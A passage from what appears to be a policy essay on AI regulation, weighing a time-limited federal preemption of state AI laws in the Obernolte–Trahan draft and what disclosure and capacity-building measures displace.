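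A date is cruder but easier to agree on. The three-year limit in the Obernolte–Trahan draft would have set such a date, with states regaining their powers unless Congress acted again. Three years may be too long if the shorter forecasts are right. The limit is still much better than an override with no end date, because supporters of stronger rules would not have to win a new vote to get the states' powers back.

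On the last question, a disclosure law on its own displaces little except some legislative time. Building technical capacity mainly takes experts away from other work, since governments, independent evaluators and AI companies compete for the same people. A ministry that hired every good evaluator could weaken the outside scrutiny it was meant to support, although the companies, which pay far more, are more likely to cause a shortage. The serious displacement comes from provisions that legislators attach to these measures. A transparency law that leaves states free to go further would look the same on a list of consensus measures as one that permanently bans stronger state rules.
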